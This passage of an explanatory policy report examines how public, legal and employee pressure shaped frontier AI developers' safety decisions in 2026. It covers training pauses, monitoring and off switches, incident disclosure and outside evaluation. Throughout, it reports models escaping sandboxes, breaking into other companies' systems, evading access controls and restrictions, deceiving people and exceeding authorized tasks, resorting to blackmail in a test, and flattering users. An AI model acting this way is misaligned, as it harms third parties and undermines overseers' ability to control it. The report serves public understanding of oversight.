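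| Parents and courts | Death or injury of a particular user | Hotline pop-up on the day of the suit; parental controls in five weeks | Rulings take years, and settlements avoid them |
| Customers | Loss of a product they like; a deal they find offensive | Promise to restore GPT-4o in one day; new contract wording in three | Attention fades, and customers may oppose a safety measure |
| Employees | Unfair terms, military work, careless management | Release from the non-criticism promise within a week | Staff profit from the company's success |
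| Investors | Threats to the value of their shares | None clearly documented | They may reward speed |

Part of the explanation is legal, because a court needs a plaintiff who has been injured. The Raines could give a judge a name, a date and a record of what ChatGPT wrote. Someone who sued over the fear of extinction in 2032 would lose for lack of an injury, even if the fear were well founded.

News stories are also stronger when they are about a particular victim. Parents can easily picture a child confiding in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the public response to Adam Raine's death partly to people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. One memorable death is poor evidence of how often chatbots contribute to suicide, but because people judge this way, companies have good reason to respond before the next story appears.

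The remedy is also usually clearer and easier to carry out. OpenAI could add parental controls without slowing its research, and anyone could check whether it had done so. Reducing the risk of catastrophe might mean delaying a model for months, and nobody could verify that the delay had prevented a disaster.

Investors have a further reason to underweight catastrophe, which economists call the judgment-proof problem: a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth. In an invented example, a developer worth $1 trillion could delay a model at a cost of $5 billion in sales, and the delay would cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefits would be

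for society: 0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion

for shareholders: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Society gains twenty times what the delay costs, but the shareholders end up $4 billion worse off. Insurance could narrow this gap if insurers paid for the damage and charged careless developers more. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

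Losing control of AI can cause harm before the worst happens. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, it harmed a company through a series of events that investigators could reconstruct. That gave Iowa's attorney general specific facts to put in a complaint, which years of open letters about the same danger had not done.

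## What frontier developers changed, and whether pressure caused it

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused training on its most capable models, and Anthropic postponed training its next one. The first pause came before the public alarm of September, so the alarm could not have caused it. Public pressure probably influenced some of the later decisions, but the companies had at least as much reason to slow down because of their own models.

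### Five demands on developers

Lawmakers, officials, employees and the public now make five main demands of frontier developers. Only some of these have the force of law.

| Demand | Who makes it | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | The EU by law; the US government through voluntary testing; most of the public | Test their own models, and sometimes give the government early access |
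| Report incidents | California and the EU by law, and New York from 2027; the White House task force | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have published incidents |
| Admit outside evaluators | Most of the public; the White House accord, which asks for audits | Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company |
| Explain release decisions | California by law, through a report on each new model | Publish test results, but withhold some of the evidence |
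| Be able to stop | Many AI employees; most Americans, who want a slowdown or a halt | OpenAI has built a central off switch for its research models |

California's SB 53 lets developers design most of their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains this as a way to avoid both writing rules too early, which may lock in measures that do not work, and writing them too late, which leaves people exposed. The report favors this approach, and two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. It acknowledges that California still needs better ways to assess models and to ensure that it learns of serious incidents.

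The laws have had at least one visible effect. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet California and EU requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It applies to models above the laws' thresholds for computing power, while the older Preparedness Framework covers measures that go beyond the law. This change is easy to trace to pressure because OpenAI gave the laws as its reason, but the new document mostly describes what the company was already doing.

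The demand for a way to shut AI down has the least legal backing. In one week of November, California and Congress produced three proposals for emergency shutdowns, none yet enacted. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objected that the proposals did not settle what evidence would justify a shutdown. Some companies now also want firmer rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate on whether to ban the most dangerous abilities.

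### OpenAI's pauses

During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from three developers broke into other organizations' computer systems. OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment. Anthropic's had internet access because of a configuration error, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Meta attributed its case to a mistake by an outside testing company.

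On August 7 OpenAI raised a second concern, saying it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). On August 18 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

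OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also set new rules. For any model at least as capable as the company's Sol, automated monitors had to watch all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools. Staff were supposed to pause the work if a monitor raised the most serious kind of alert and they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was false. The monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watched.

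These measures took money and time, so they were more than a statement of intent. Experts estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But the delay to Astra was short. OpenAI had released it by September 11, and so many people were using it that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

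The second pause began on September 20, when a model in training found a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This was much longer than the 30-minute rule from August seemed to allow. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

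Later that month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

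### Staged reviews and published failures

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes three stages for a model, with a safety review before each move to the next. In the first stage, research, the company trains the model without internet access because it thinks it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. In the second, employees use the model for real work, and the model can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. The third stage is public release. Outsiders also test the most capable models before they are released.

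The off switch applies to the research stage. Once somebody gives the order, a central system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the output also stops if the central system fails. This is an improvement on two and a half hours, provided that somebody gives the order promptly, but in September the human decision was the slow part.

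OpenAI's staff still conduct the reviews, and a committee of board members oversees them. The company wants the reviews to develop into safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI has not yet promised to meet that standard.

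OpenAI has gone further in publishing its failures. By October 16 it had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, a model in training got around the access controls of a government statistics website. Any employee can propose a case for publication, and the company's safety advisory group settles disagreements. OpenAI says it investigates a failed safeguard even if no harm resulted, but it publishes only when it considers this possible and appropriate.

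### Anthropic's changes of direction

Anthropic weakened its safety framework in February 2026 and began to slow down nine months later. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic (2026) announced a third version on February 24 that no longer contained this promise.

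Anthropic blamed competition and the lack of regulation for ending its commitment to safety pauses (Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treated it as a question of trust, noting that the company had abandoned a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

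GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a more balanced account. Anthropic kept its existing precautions and added Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals with dates. It also turned some of the strictest security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Under the new version, Anthropic tells outsiders more about the risks but no longer says in advance when it will stop.

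Anthropic (2026) lists four more versions, the last of which took effect on July 8 and was still current on December 2. The alarm in September has therefore not changed the text of the framework. It may have changed the roadmap, since in October Anthropic added a promise to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)). In the same update, the company reported that it had finished a better system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The alarm did not prompt that work, since Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company had set the goal in February.

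A larger change came on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI developers needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", though he still considered a halt neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Outsiders can check the release pause but not the training delay, because only Anthropic knows when training would otherwise have started.

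### What outside evaluators could see

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that one of Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, and METR found most of the evidence clearly presented. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of a report on the danger that AI would speed up AI research. It found that this report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the risk.

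METR had better access for its next major review of the same danger, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research, and that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the trend. Five days later Anthropic said it had met its own framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

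The November assessment also shows the limits of outside review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because a description of how AI speeds up research would be useful to a competitor. But readers must trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see, and METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation to see it. In its review of the earlier report, METR marked the conclusions that rested on private evidence but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold it (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

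As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. That would make it harder for a developer to choose what the evaluators see, though it would not settle what they may publish.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have changed less, or said less about their changes. In 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. That September, it widened its safety framework to cover models that might resist correction or shutdown, a year before the danger became front-page news. Semafor reported that DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI's August pause shows that a company can slow down alone for at least a few weeks.

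In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. In August 2026 it disclosed its own break-in. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. xAI gave way to pressure most clearly in January 2026, when it restricted Grok's editing of images of real people after the outcry over sexualized pictures.

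Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House accord in September. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed there that companies had to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). But none of the three appears to have announced a training pause like OpenAI's. Since they faced much the same public mood as OpenAI and Anthropic, that mood alone cannot be enough to make a developer pause training.

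### A test by dates

Coxon's resignation on September 8 divides the changes into those that his warning might have influenced and those that it could not have.

| Date in 2026 | Change | After the resignation? | Most likely immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | No | Competition |
| Before July 20 | OpenAI suspends internal use of a long-running model | No | The model's behavior |
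| August 18 | OpenAI announces its first training pause | No | The summer break-in and Astra's test results |
| Early September | OpenAI announces plans for reporting misbehavior | No | The summer's incidents |
| September 9 | OpenAI calls for mandatory federal rules | By one day | Uncertain |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes his first essay on slowing down | By four days | Uncertain |
| September 20 | OpenAI's second pause begins | Yes | A new escape |
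| November 30 | Anthropic announces its delay | Yes | Uncertain |

OpenAI was limiting its own models before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, described how the company had suspended internal use of a model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions. The company had restored access several weeks before publication.

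OpenAI's call for federal rules came just after the resignation, but the timing is weak evidence that the resignation caused it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four California bills and asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements, which a company would rarely settle overnight. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of the recent jump in AI's abilities, and referred to a plan for reporting misbehavior that the company had shared the week before. Coxon's warning may have affected the timing or tone of the post, but probably not the policy.

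The second pause is harder to interpret. A model's escape clearly triggered it, but OpenAI stopped its most capable training for 11 days even though this escape was much less serious than the one in July. This time the model asked a chatbot some questions and did not break into another company. OpenAI may have been more careful because the public was watching, or it may have been following the stricter standards it had adopted in August, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

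Anthropic's change of position looks most like a response to public pressure. On August 14 the company said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Within a month, after its own researchers had publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, Amodei was arguing for a slower pace, and in November the company delayed a model. However, Anthropic was also learning that AI was speeding up its research, which would have given a careful company reason to slow down even without public pressure.

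### The other causes

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards in August were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reported. But in its announcement, OpenAI named the Hugging Face incident and Astra as the two developments that had made the work more urgent. In Astra's case, OpenAI was following its own Preparedness Framework, which committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the critical level. Anthropic had dropped its comparable promise six months earlier and did not pause in August. The comparison is rough because the two companies' models and incidents differed, but it suggests that a written commitment can matter even when nobody can enforce it.

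Employee pressure is a plausible cause of the first pause because it began before the pause. OpenAI's word for the slowdown, "pacing", came from a letter that AI employees had signed in July. Several of the company's senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. An employer has an obvious reason to prevent that, but one outsider's prediction is weak evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

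Government pressure explains the delayed releases better than the pauses. The federal process of 2026 concerned access to finished models before release, while OpenAI paused training. Lawmakers responded to the summer's disclosures by promoting a "kill switch" bill, but they had passed nothing. The influence of liability is hard to assess from outside. The state lawsuits that cite the break-in came in October, too late to cause the August pause, though OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen claims from the companies whose systems its models had entered.

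In August, both companies were preparing to sell shares, but only one paused, so the offerings cannot explain the difference. A planned offering also gives a company reasons both to pause and not to, because investors dislike a model that attacks other businesses but also dislike delays. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading on November 19. It had less to lose by then than during the sale, but nothing public shows when it made the decision.

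Competitors also push each other both toward and away from safety. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it has since proposed that developers agree on thresholds beyond which each must show that its safeguards work (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold. Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he claims that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, but one case from the summer supports him. After OpenAI reported its break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed three incidents within days.

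### The penalty for disclosure

A developer that looks hard for failures and publishes them will appear more dangerous than one that does not look. OpenAI now monitors nearly all use of its frontier models, so it will find misbehavior that a less watchful company would miss. Comparing the two companies by their number of published incidents would therefore be misleading.

The incentive to stay silent depends on the chance of exposure. In an invented example, publishing an incident would lose a developer $10 million in business, while hiding it would lose $30 million if the story came out. With a 20 percent chance of exposure, the average cost of silence is

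0.20 × $30 million = $6 million

so the company saves money by hiding the incident. Disclosure becomes cheaper only when the chance of exposure is above one in three (10 ÷ 30). Adding California's maximum fine of $1 million to the cost of getting caught lowers this threshold only from 33 to 32 percent. Protecting whistleblowers may do more, because it raises the chance of exposure. Confidential reporting lowers the cost of being honest. California keeps incident reports out of its public records for this reason, but the public then learns about individual cases mainly from companies that choose to publish them.

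Reporters and campaigners have sometimes responded to developers' openness with criticism. When Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, Android Authority called it a "pinkie promise" in a headline. After Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for accelerating research, the Future of Life Institute condemned it for racing toward AI that improves itself (Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). The November policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) cited "one disclosure after another of models behaving dangerously" as a reason to regulate the companies. These critics may well be right about the danger, but a lawyer at a company that discloses less could cite the same examples as reasons to publish nothing.

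There is much less evidence that customers penalize developers for disclosing safety problems. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a staged test, and the story was covered worldwide. The company's annualized revenue still rose from about $1 billion at the start of that year to more than $5 billion by August. In September 2026 OpenAI had too much demand for Astra, the model it had publicly described as possibly critical. Business customers may even take such reports as proof that a developer tests its products properly. However, both companies were growing so quickly that a modest loss of customers would not have been noticeable.

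Openness has also earned some praise. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling future safety concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded developers on safety, based partly on what they disclosed. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and both Meta and xAI a D. Specialists and some job applicants notice such grades, but few newspaper readers do.

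No study has compared coverage of companies that disclosed incidents with coverage of companies that hid similar ones, and hidden incidents are hard to find. The examples suggest that disclosure brings bad headlines and political trouble but little commercial damage. If so, requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident would remove most of the disadvantage, because no company would look worse just for being honest. In his post, Lehane asked for federal requirements of this kind, which would suit a company that already publishes more than its rivals.

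### Whether developers should follow public opinion

The first argument for following the public is about consent, since everyone would bear the consequences of a catastrophe, including people who never use AI or own shares in an AI company. The developers admit that their authority is hard to defend. Lehane wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that democratically accountable standards should replace this system. Executives also have large personal stakes in continuing AI development, so their claim to know better than the public deserves suspicion.

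But the public reacts to what it can see. In September more Americans feared people misusing AI than AI agents acting on their own, although the summer's break-ins were failures of control. OpenAI's monitoring of models in training uses a lot of computing power, and customers won't notice it. If a company let complaints decide its priorities, it might move staff from that work to whatever problem was in the news. Customers had already persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, a model that flattered its users.

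Public opinion also changes with poll wording and the week's events, while security engineering takes months. A developer that tightened its rules after each scandal and relaxed them when attention faded would be hard to trust. Some dangerous decisions never become public, such as letting employees use a model that has access to the company's source code.

These objections apply mainly to letting the public choose particular safeguards, and much less to letting it decide how much risk is acceptable and who should check. The most popular demand in the polls was for independent safety standards, even if they slowed development, and this demand does not prioritize visible harms over hidden ones. Slowing down, which Amodei also proposes, was more popular than stopping. A developer could accept the public's answer on these points and leave the choice of monitors and test environments to specialists.

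People need an estimate of the risk before they can say whether they accept it, so the two tasks can't be cleanly separated. The best estimates currently come from the companies. METR has seen more than most outsiders, but its readers cannot examine the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Until someone independent can publish a fuller account, the public can tell developers to be careful but has no good way to judge whether they are careful enough.
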